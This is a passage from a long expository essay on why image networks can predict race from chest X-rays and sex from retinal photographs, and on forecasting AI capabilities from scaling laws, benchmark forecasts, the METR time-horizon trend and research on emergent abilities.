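| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

They also tried removing suspected cues from the images. Some studies have found higher average bone density in Black patients, so they clipped the brightest pixels, where bone shows up. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. The AUC was also above 0.9 for all three groups on X-rays with no sign of disease. The only large drop came from training on images with an equal distribution of diseases, which gave an AUC of 0.75. A smaller training set may explain this drop, since balancing a collection often means discarding images, but the result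 doesn't rule out disease as a cue.

Degrading the images had surprisingly little effect on the predictions. A high-pass filter removes broad shapes and keeps fine detail. After strong high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. Shrinking the images to 160×160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4×4 pixels the networks did better than guessing.

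Heat maps did not locate the cause either. Covering the regions they marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. When the researchers divided the X-rays into a 3×3 grid, removing any one cell made little difference. In most cases, a network did almost as well with a single cell as with the whole picture.

### Many weak cues, or one repeated everywhere

Testing causes one at a time can fail even if every suspect on the list is guilty. If n independent cues each have an AUC of a when used alone, all of them together have

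AUC = Φ( √n · z(a) )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre, and z is the inverse of Φ. The formula assumes that each cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. For a cue with an AUC of 0.60, z is 0.25. For an AUC of 0.97, z is 1.88, so about 55 such cues are enough to reach it. Removing one would lower the AUC only from 0.970 to 0.969.

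The single-cell result counts against the simplest version of this idea. If separate cues were spread evenly over the X-ray, one cell would contain a ninth of them, and the AUC would fall from 0.97 to about 0.73. The AUC hardly fell, so different parts of the X-ray must carry much the same information. That would happen if the cue were something that affects the whole image, such as a property of the tissue or how the machine took and processed the picture. Differences between machines or hospitals are unlikely to be the main cause, because networks trained on images from one type of equipment or one hospital also did well.

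Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested an extreme version of the whole-image idea. For each of 298,827 X-rays, they calculated the percentage of pixels with each shade of grey and discarded everything else. Shuffling the pixels would not change these percentages, so they contain no information about the shape of the ribs, heart or lungs. A model made of many small decision trees still predicted race from them with an AUC of 0.77. This narrows the possible causes, but it is still unclear which one is responsible, because the body's tissues, the exposure and the processing software can all change the shades of grey.

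Some of the signal apparently comes from how staff take the X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) for the finding that technical factors such as the view (the direction in which the beam passes through the body) are major contributors. If hospitals use one view more often for some groups than for others, anything that reveals the view also helps to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that the imaging process was independent of race in two of their collections.

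Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, automated the search for causes. They trained a vision transformer to predict race and selected X-rays that it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. Language models then looked at small samples from both groups and proposed differences in words. Another model measured how well each description c fitted each image x, giving a match v(x, c), and the program ranked the descriptions by

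score(c) = average v(x, c) in group A − average v(x, c) in group B

The highest-ranked descriptions for the White group included the position of catheters and breathing tubes. Those for the Asian group often mentioned normal lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on such non-biological factors.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The program can only propose differences that a radiology report might mention, so it would be unlikely to find a slight shift in grey levels. Shen and colleagues also did not rerun the classifier with the tubes removed. Most single cells of the grid are enough to predict race, and few of them would contain a catheter tip, so it is unlikely to be the main cue.

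The formula above gives a rough idea of how much these studies explain. Under its assumptions, the evidence in a set of cues is proportional to z². Grey-level counts, with an AUC of 0.77, would then contain about 15% of the evidence needed for an AUC of 0.97. Age, sex, disease and build together would contain about 4%, and body-mass index less than 1%. The scores come from different collections and the cues overlap, so the percentages are approximate and cannot be added together. None of these studies has come close to an AUC of 0.97 using cues that people can name, and most of the ability remains unexplained.

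### Sex from photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) were trying to predict heart disease. They trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several risk factors, including sex. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on both test collections, and age to within about three and a half years on average.

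Poplin and colleagues trained separate, smaller and less accurate networks to produce the heat maps. Ophthalmologists examined 100 of the maps for each risk factor without knowing which factor it was. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps don't come from the networks that scored 0.97, and they don't show how the disc differs between men and women.

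Later evidence pointed to other parts of the eye. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians trained a network without writing any code, and it reached an AUC of 0.93. On photographs from another centre, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. The disease may have hidden a cue there, although it could also have made the photographs differ from the training photographs in other ways.

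Such a cue may have a physical basis. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner retinas around the fovea, even after adjusting for eye length. Thickness is hard to judge from a flat photograph. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, Munk and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

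Another approach is to test how well conventional measurements of the eye can predict sex. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used 42 measurements: 36 colour values from nine places, the angles of four major blood vessels, the angle from the disc to the fovea, and how oval the disc is. In people over 40, a weighted sum of these separated men from women with an AUC of 0.80. (The paper compares its 80.4% with a network's "97% accuracy", but both figures are AUCs.) By the same rough calculation as for the X-rays, the measurements contain about a fifth of the evidence needed for an AUC of 0.97.

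Because the weights are readable, this work also described how men's and women's retinas differ. Compared with men, women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc. But according to the 2026 paper, the specific features behind the networks' predictions remain elusive.

An earlier study of 109 schoolchildren suggests why no single feature stands out. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) photographed the children's retinas every year and combined 54 measurements to predict sex. The AUC was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. At the oldest age, only five measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and even those overlapped heavily. The researchers argue that networks likewise combine many small differences. The sample was small,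 but the increase around puberty suggests that the measurements reflect real development rather than a camera artefact.

### Turning heat maps into hypotheses

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used explanations of a network to find ideas to test. They trained a VGG-16 network on photographs of healthy eyes. Heat maps made with Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels. They also used gradient ascent to alter photographs so that the network would classify them as more "male" or more "female". The "male" pictures gained extra tube-like structures and a sharper disc.

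The researchers drew 14 hypotheses from these images, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men". They measured each property in 100 new photographs, selected nine hypotheses, and tested those on another 400. The table gives each difference as the gap between the averages for men and women, divided by the standard deviation.

| Hypothesis | First 100 photographs | Next 400 | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
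| More vessel junctions in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel cover in men, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel cover in men, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
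| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel cover in men, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

The differences shrank sharply in the second set, as often happens when researchers pick the most promising results from a small sample. Without the second test, the team would have reported four differences that did not replicate.

Guided Grad-CAM had failed the test with random weights, so the disc and vessels might have stood out in its maps only because they are the most prominent outlines in a retinal photograph. That matters less here, because a misleading map would only have led to a hypothesis that failed when tested. But the tests showed that men's and women's eyes differ in these five ways, not that the network uses the differences. Showing that would require editing the vessels in a photograph and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

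Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could use the findings. In each trial, 26 ophthalmologists saw one photograph from a man and one from a woman and had to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, their accuracy rose to 65.9%. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. The researchers compare these results with research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which novices matched professionals after being told what to look for.

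This task measures the same thing as AUC, so the ophthalmologists' score corresponds to 0.66. The study's own network, trained on only about 3,300 images, scored 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people had learned everything there was to learn from the network. This is hard to know, because the training included 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. People may have picked up cues of their own from these, and no comparison group practised without the descriptions.

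In *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), published by VCHRI, the Vancouver research institute involved, the senior researcher Ipek Oruç says the work "opens the black box of AI". That is too generous, because an AUC of 0.66 amounts to about 5% of the evidence needed for 0.97, and the network studied was much weaker than the one that caused the surprise.

The vessel findings also need checking on more people. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the hypotheses specified a direction, but with two-sided tests only the first three differences in the table would be significant. *The German National Cohort*, which measured about 28,000 eyes, found slightly higher vessel density in women. Both results could be correct, because density over the whole photograph differs from the number of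 branches or the cover in one quarter, but the larger study does not support the general idea that men have more prominent vessels.

### Why the retinal search got further

The two searches reached similar AUCs, 0.80 with simple measurements of retinas and 0.77 with grey-level counts from X-rays. The retinal search still got further, because it measured named features that a doctor can learn to look for, such as a darker area around the disc. A doctor cannot use the fact that slightly more pixels in an X-ray have a particular shade of grey.

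The eye also makes the work easier because every healthy retina has one disc, one fovea and a few major vessels in roughly the same arrangement, and ophthalmologists already had ways to measure them. Delavari and colleagues could exclude diseased eyes and flip photographs of right eyes to line up with left ones. The signal in X-rays has no such landmarks, since it remains in fragments where a radiologist can't identify any anatomy.

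Sex affects how the body develops, so researchers have reason to expect physical differences in the eye. But self-reported race is a social category, and Gichoya and colleagues stress that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. A network that predicts race may therefore be combining traces of physical differences with signs of where, how and why people were X-rayed. Even a complete explanation might be a long list of unrelated causes that changes from one hospital to another.

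The difference in method probably mattered less. Gichoya and colleagues tested causes that doctors already suspected, while Delavari and colleagues drew their hypotheses from the network. But conventional eye measurements reached a higher AUC than people trained on those hypotheses. The most useful part of Delavari's method may be using new photographs at each stage, which researchers could also do with X-rays. For instance, they could write down specific predictions about exposure or tissue, test them at a second hospital, and then edit the X-rays to see whether the network's output changes.

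### Abilities that nobody was looking for

Existing methods could already predict race from X-rays and sex from retinal images before anyone suspected it. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race without a specially designed model, and Poplin and colleagues found that they could predict sex while looking for signs of heart disease. In each case, the first evidence was a high score on new images, and researchers looked for an explanation afterwards. Someone forecasting a model's abilities from what experts can see in the data would have missed both.

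A network trained for another purpose may also contain some information about race. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze its weights, and trained only a final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.64 on X-rays from the same collection and 0.62 on a second collection. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC for race on the second collection to 0.59, with almost no effect on diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.57, but also cut the diagnostic AUC from 0.74 to 0.70.

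These scores are far below 0.97. Neither the presence of information about race nor unequal error rates prove that the network uses race as a shortcut in diagnosis. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. In one hospital, 107 of them had significantly different false-alarm rates for different racial groups, although none differed significantly in AUC. The same pattern appeared when the image-processing part of the model had random weights, so it does not depend on anything that part had learned.

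There are probably other cases besides X-rays and retinas. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) found that measurements of brain structure predicted self-reported race well above chance. The researchers had not expected this either. A neuroradiologist could not easily do the same from a brain scan.

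## Forecasting capabilities from measured performance

Researchers can often predict how accurate a network will be without knowing how it will work. They train several small networks, measure how the error falls as the networks or their training sets grow, and extend the curve. This method can be used on opaque networks because it relies only on measured error.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula fitted to such measurements. The usual form is

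error = a · n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training images, and a, b and c are the constants that fit best. In other versions, n is the number of weights or the amount of computation. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as n grows. The constant c is the irreducible error, which would remain however many images the network was trained on.

With b = 0.3, ten times the data multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. Suppose a network trained on one million images has an error of 30%, of which 10 points are irreducible. Ten million images would halve the other 20 points, giving an error of 20%. Another tenfold increase would lower the error by only 5 points, to 15%.

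The hardest constant to estimate is c, because its effect is small until the curve starts to flatten. The errors at one and ten million images also fit a curve with c = 0 and b = 0.18, which gives very different forecasts:

| Training images | Error if c = 10 and b = 0.3 (%) | Error if c = 0 and b = 0.18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 | 30 |
| 10 million | 20 | 20 |
| 100 million | 15 | 13.3 |
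| 1 billion | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| 100 billion | 10.6 | 4.0 |

A measurement at 100 million images would distinguish the two curves if chance differences between training runs changed the error by less than about a point.

An early study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), suggests using these curves to compare designs on small data sets, which takes less computation. It also warns that a training set can be too small to show the trend, and that badly tuned networks sometimes do no better than guessing even with enough data. A chance-level score may therefore mean that the network needs better settings rather than more images.

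### Where the curves bend

Measured error curves flatten for several reasons. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) enlarged a convolutional network while keeping the number of CIFAR-10 training images fixed. As the network grew, its error fell along a power law, then levelled off at a value that depended on the number of images.

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained networks with 5 million to nearly 2 billion weights on up to 3 billion images. The amount of computation C varied more than ten-thousandfold, but the simple power law held over only a little more than a hundredfold range. They needed a fourth constant, d, to fit the rest:

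error = a · (C + d)^(−b) + c

The largest networks did worse than the power law predicted, which c accounts for, and the smallest did better. Without d, the formula gives an error above 100% when C is close to zero, but a network that guesses among 1,000 equally common classes is wrong 99.9% of the time.

Too little training data could also limit a network's performance. A network with about 300 million weights stopped improving at an error of 27% when trained on 30 million images, but reached 19% with more. A network with 5.5 million weights performed equally well with every size of training set. A curve may therefore flatten because the network is too small or the images are too few, and performance on the task may still be able to improve.

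The remaining error, c, can also change. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits a similar curve to models that classify ImageNet pictures without training on its labels. It attributes the remaining error partly to the task and partly to the learning method, so a new method could lower it. Zhai and colleagues gained about one percentage point by switching to a larger image collection, without increasing network size or training time. They caution that their results may not hold for other designs or larger scales. A scaling law can only predict the effect of scaling up the same training recipe.

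### From familiar images to unfamiliar ones

Scaling laws usually predict accuracy on images like those used in training. Networks do worse on other images, but often by a predictable amount. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, each on familiar images and on a shifted set, such as photographs from different cameras. They rescaled the accuracies with z, the inverse bell-curve function used above to compare AUCs, and found that many of the results lay close to a straight line:

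z(accuracy on shifted images) = m · z(accuracy on familiar images) + k

If m were 1 and k were −0.5, a network with 84% accuracy on familiar images would score 69% on the shifted ones, and a network with 98% would score 94%. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Familiar images | Shifted images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
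| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Pictures from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on shifted ones. Much older methods, such as giving a picture the label of the most similar training picture, fell on the same line. Someone could therefore use a scaling law to predict a future network's accuracy on familiar images, then use the line to predict its accuracy on shifted ones.

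The method fails on some shifts, including a change of hospital. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from a new one, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and training on more heavily altered pictures only reduced it. The method also failed on CIFAR-10 pictures with a certain kind of random noise added.

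Nobody can tell from scores on familiar images whether results at a new hospital will follow the line. Finding out requires labelled images from that hospital, and anyone who has those can test the network directly. The line is more useful for predicting how the next network will perform in a setting where earlier networks have already been tested.

### Karpathy's photograph

In October 2012, the computer vision researcher Andrej Karpathy discussed a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while a colleague weighs himself. To get the joke, he wrote in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), a viewer must work out, among other things, which people are reflections in mirrors, how a scale works, what the man on it can't see, and why the people behind him are smiling. Karpathy concluded that computers were "very, very far" from managing this.

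In March 2023, about ten and a half years later, OpenAI showed its model GPT-4 explaining what was funny about a picture. Karpathy gave no date, so readers can disagree about whether ten years counts as "very, very far". The original photograph is no longer a fair test, because a model may have learned the joke from Karpathy's post or from later discussions of it, such as *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024).

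Karpathy was more clearly wrong about what progress would require. He doubted that much more data and a few improvements to training would be enough, and suspected that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world. GPT-4 had no body and learned from huge amounts of data.

The abilities also appeared in an unexpected order. Karpathy's list includes understanding the three-dimensional layout of the room, which seems more basic than understanding what other people are thinking. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven multimodal models from 2024 and 2025 on standard vision tasks, such as outlining objects and judging depth. The models did notably better at tasks about what things are than at tasks about geometry. They were well behind the best specialised networks on every task.

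Some of that gap may come from the test, because most of the models could answer only in text and the researchers had to break each task into a chain of written questions. Models that reason before answering did better on geometry, and models released in late 2026 may have closed more of the gap. Still, a specialised network judged the distance to a scale better than a model that could explain a joke about the scale.

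No trend in 2012 would have helped Karpathy much in predicting when a network could explain a joke. The main tests measured how well systems could give each picture one label or draw boxes around objects. Someone who had correctly predicted how fast ImageNet errors would fall over the next three years would still not have known when a network could explain a joke.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

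Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran a forecasting contest. In August 2021, forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on four tests by the end of June 2022. Two of the tests were about vision. One involved labelling actions in SSv2 videos, and the other involved classifying CIFAR-10 pictures altered to mislead the network.

| Test | Forecast (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
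| SSv2 (video) | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 50.3 |

The vision forecasts were off by less than four points, and both results fell within the forecasters' 90% intervals. Robustness to adversarial changes was the only test on which progress was slower than expected. Both language results fell outside the intervals. If the intervals had been right and the tests independent, the chance of two or more misses out of four would have been only about 5%, but the tests were not independent, since better language models raise both MMLU and MATH scores.

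When the forecast was made, the best MATH score was 6.9% and few kinds of model had been tried, so there was hardly a trend to extend. A separate group of paid forecasters did no better. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Forecasts in a later survey were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, scored the predictions that 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI, made for the end of 2025. The table gives the median forecast.

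| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close before a correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% and doubled the forecast's error. Even so, the forecasters correctly expected large gains on every test. They did worse on consequences outside the tests. They predicted that three leading AI companies would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help to create biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI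 did raise it.

The median forecast can be good even when individual forecasts are poor. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the right answer. Readers who expected rapid progress and readers who expected little were both overconfident on the other questions too.

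### The METR trend

The best-known trend in AI forecasting in 2026 comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly about software, not vision. In the basic version, if p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and H is the horizon, then

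log( p / (1 − p) ) = k · (log H − log t)

When t equals H, the right side is 0 and p is 50%. The positive constant k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) reported in January that its original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. Another year of growth from 27 hours would give about 270 hours at the faster rate and about 90 at the slower one, so a forecaster has to choose which period's growth rate to use.

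Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey scored by Epoch AI, describes such a decision in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra predicted 24 to allow for faster progress. A model released soon afterwards had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra decided in early 2026 that 24 was too low. November's figure of 27 hours isn't directly comparable with the 24-hour forecast because it comes from a new set of harder tasks.

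The horizons themselves are uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That could happen if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

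Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate, rather than assume, how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. The step in difficulty from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much smaller than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. A run of quick doublings between 2 and 30 minutes could be mistaken for a burst of progress.

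A trend over time can also change suddenly. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its language models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have underestimated the new rate by a factor of about seven. This needn't contradict any scaling law, because scaling laws relate loss to data, size or computation, while this trend relates it to the date. Loss can start falling faster over time when a company trains much larger models or finds a better method, even if the scaling laws still hold.

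It is also unclear how far the METR trend applies to other work. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and training can reward correct ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer than the tasks that models managed in those companies' own work. These ratios cast more doubt on the extrapolations than on METR's measurements, since real work is messier than test tasks.

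### Predicting a score and predicting an ability

All the successful forecasts above were for tests that already had past results. Nobody could have forecast in the same way that models would recognise race from X-rays, because there were no earlier scores to extend. A scaling law for diagnosing pneumonia from the same X-rays would have predicted only the error rate for pneumonia.

Test scores aren't always enough to forecast an ability. While every model scores at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A rising score can also be hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of a temperature scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A five-point gain on a test might reflect a minor improvement or a major new ability.

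Forecasters of a new ability therefore have to guess how it relates to the things they can measure, and their guesses can change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when AI systems will be so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026, the team member who expected the fastest progress gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, the whole team thought it would probably happen in 2027. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that one company was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is still only an indirect measure of the ability.

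Researchers could easily discover and measure some unknown abilities of image networks. Hospital collections record many facts about each patient, and a network could be trained to predict every one of them from the patient's images, including those that no doctor would expect to see there. Poplin and colleagues were doing roughly this when they found that a network could predict a patient's sex from images of the retina. The approach can't find an ability for which nobody has recorded the right answers.

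## What an explanation of the mechanism would add to a forecast

Anyone who extends a curve assumes that whatever made it rise will continue. For image networks, nobody can say in detail what that is, which suggests an argument against confident forecasts of new abilities:

1. A trend continues only as long as its causes do.
2. Knowing how networks do something would show which causes matter.
3. For most abilities, nobody has this knowledge.
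4. Forecasts of new abilities are therefore weakly grounded.

Trends depend on their causes. For example, the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images did not hold for tumour samples from a new hospital. But causes can persist for years without anyone identifying them. Not knowing the causes makes it harder to tell when a trend will break, though it doesn't make the trend more likely to break.

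Knowing a mechanism can support a prediction that could not be made from a trend. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 came across an orchid whose nectar lay in a spur nearly 30 cm long. Darwin reasoned that some insect must pollinate it, and predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a long enough tongue. The moth was discovered more than forty years later. Understanding part of a network may not help as much. The people who traced the curve circuit could predict its response to a new drawing, but not whether a larger network would recognise more breeds of dog.

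There is good evidence that this knowledge is mostly missing. No account describes any vision network's computation from pixels to label. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers describe models in great detail after training but rarely predict beforehand what a model will do, except for its loss. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that a mathematical theory of the learning process is emerging.

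The conclusion is too broad, because the forecasters who did well on SSv2 didn't know how any network recognises an action. The argument applies mainly to abilities with no past scores.

### Claims that a network can never do something

If not knowing the mechanism weakens a forecast that a kind of network will soon do a task, it equally weakens a forecast that it never will. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Without that change, PaLM, a later model with the same basic design and 540 billion weights, did better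 than guessing.

A sound forecast that a network will never do something also needs a mechanism, and sometimes there is one. A BagNet, for instance, can't learn to use the arrangement of its patches, however long it trains. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. These limits are much narrower than what most people mean by "never", since they apply to one design at one size, and an engineer can enlarge the patches or add layers.

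### The case for trends alone

The strongest reply to the argument is that people have forecast many technologies well from trends alone. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades, and companies planned around that rate. Biderman and colleagues mention that the Wright brothers relied on tables of lift and drag measured in a wind tunnel, long before a full theory of flight existed. They also accept that someone could predict a property of a model by fitting a curve to earlier training runs, without understanding it.

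Knowing a mechanism also does not by itself reveal what it will do at a larger scale. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) cites the physicist Philip Anderson's view that complex systems can have new properties nobody could predict, even from a precise understanding of their parts. Neural networks are a good example, because every multiplication in them is already known.

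This reply is convincing for quantities that people already measure, but less so as a general rule, because people remember the trends that lasted, which makes famous trends a biased sample. Engineers also knew a good deal about why transistors could shrink. The transistor curve predicted how many transistors a chip would have, but forecasting new abilities is closer to predicting what people would do with those transistors.

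### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Trends would be least useful if abilities appeared without warning. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. For instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion weights, while LaMDA, another family of models, needed 68 billion.

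Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and a answer counts only when all K digits are right, then, treating the digits as independent,

score = p^K

They produced jumps on purpose in vision networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden new abilities. Small convolutional networks of increasing size became steadily better at reading single handwritten digits. When a network got credit only for reading a whole set of digits correctly, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. With ten digits, the formula gives:

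| Correct on one digit (%) | Correct on all ten (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 35 |
| 99 | 90 |

A test with 100 sets of digits would probably record no successes for the weakest network. Schaeffer and colleagues produced a similar jump with networks that compress and rebuild photographs. They counted as successes only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a cutoff. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

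The jump still matters to someone who needs a ten-digit account number read correctly, but they could have anticipated it by measuring accuracy on single digits. A forecaster therefore mainly needs to know whether anything measurable improves before the jump, and often something does. Wei and colleagues themselves found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss was falling while accuracy was still close to guessing. They point out that this didn't tell them how large a model would have to be before its accuracy rose.

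Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all jumps are illusions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a measure with no cutoff. That probability still rose noticeably only after the loss in general training had fallen below a certain level.

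In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that fits both sides' evidence. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, tested them on 40-digit numbers, and repeated this with hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many network sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

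Suppose networks of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning an ability. The average success rate over many runs rises steadily with size. If someone trains only one network of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, and they may conclude that a network must reach the third size to learn the ability. In the addition task, some networks succeeded at much smaller sizes than most others did. A forecaster therefore needs the probability of success at each size, but few companies could afford to train their largest model many times to measure it.

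To check whether a jump is real, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the jump.

### Equal scores, different networks

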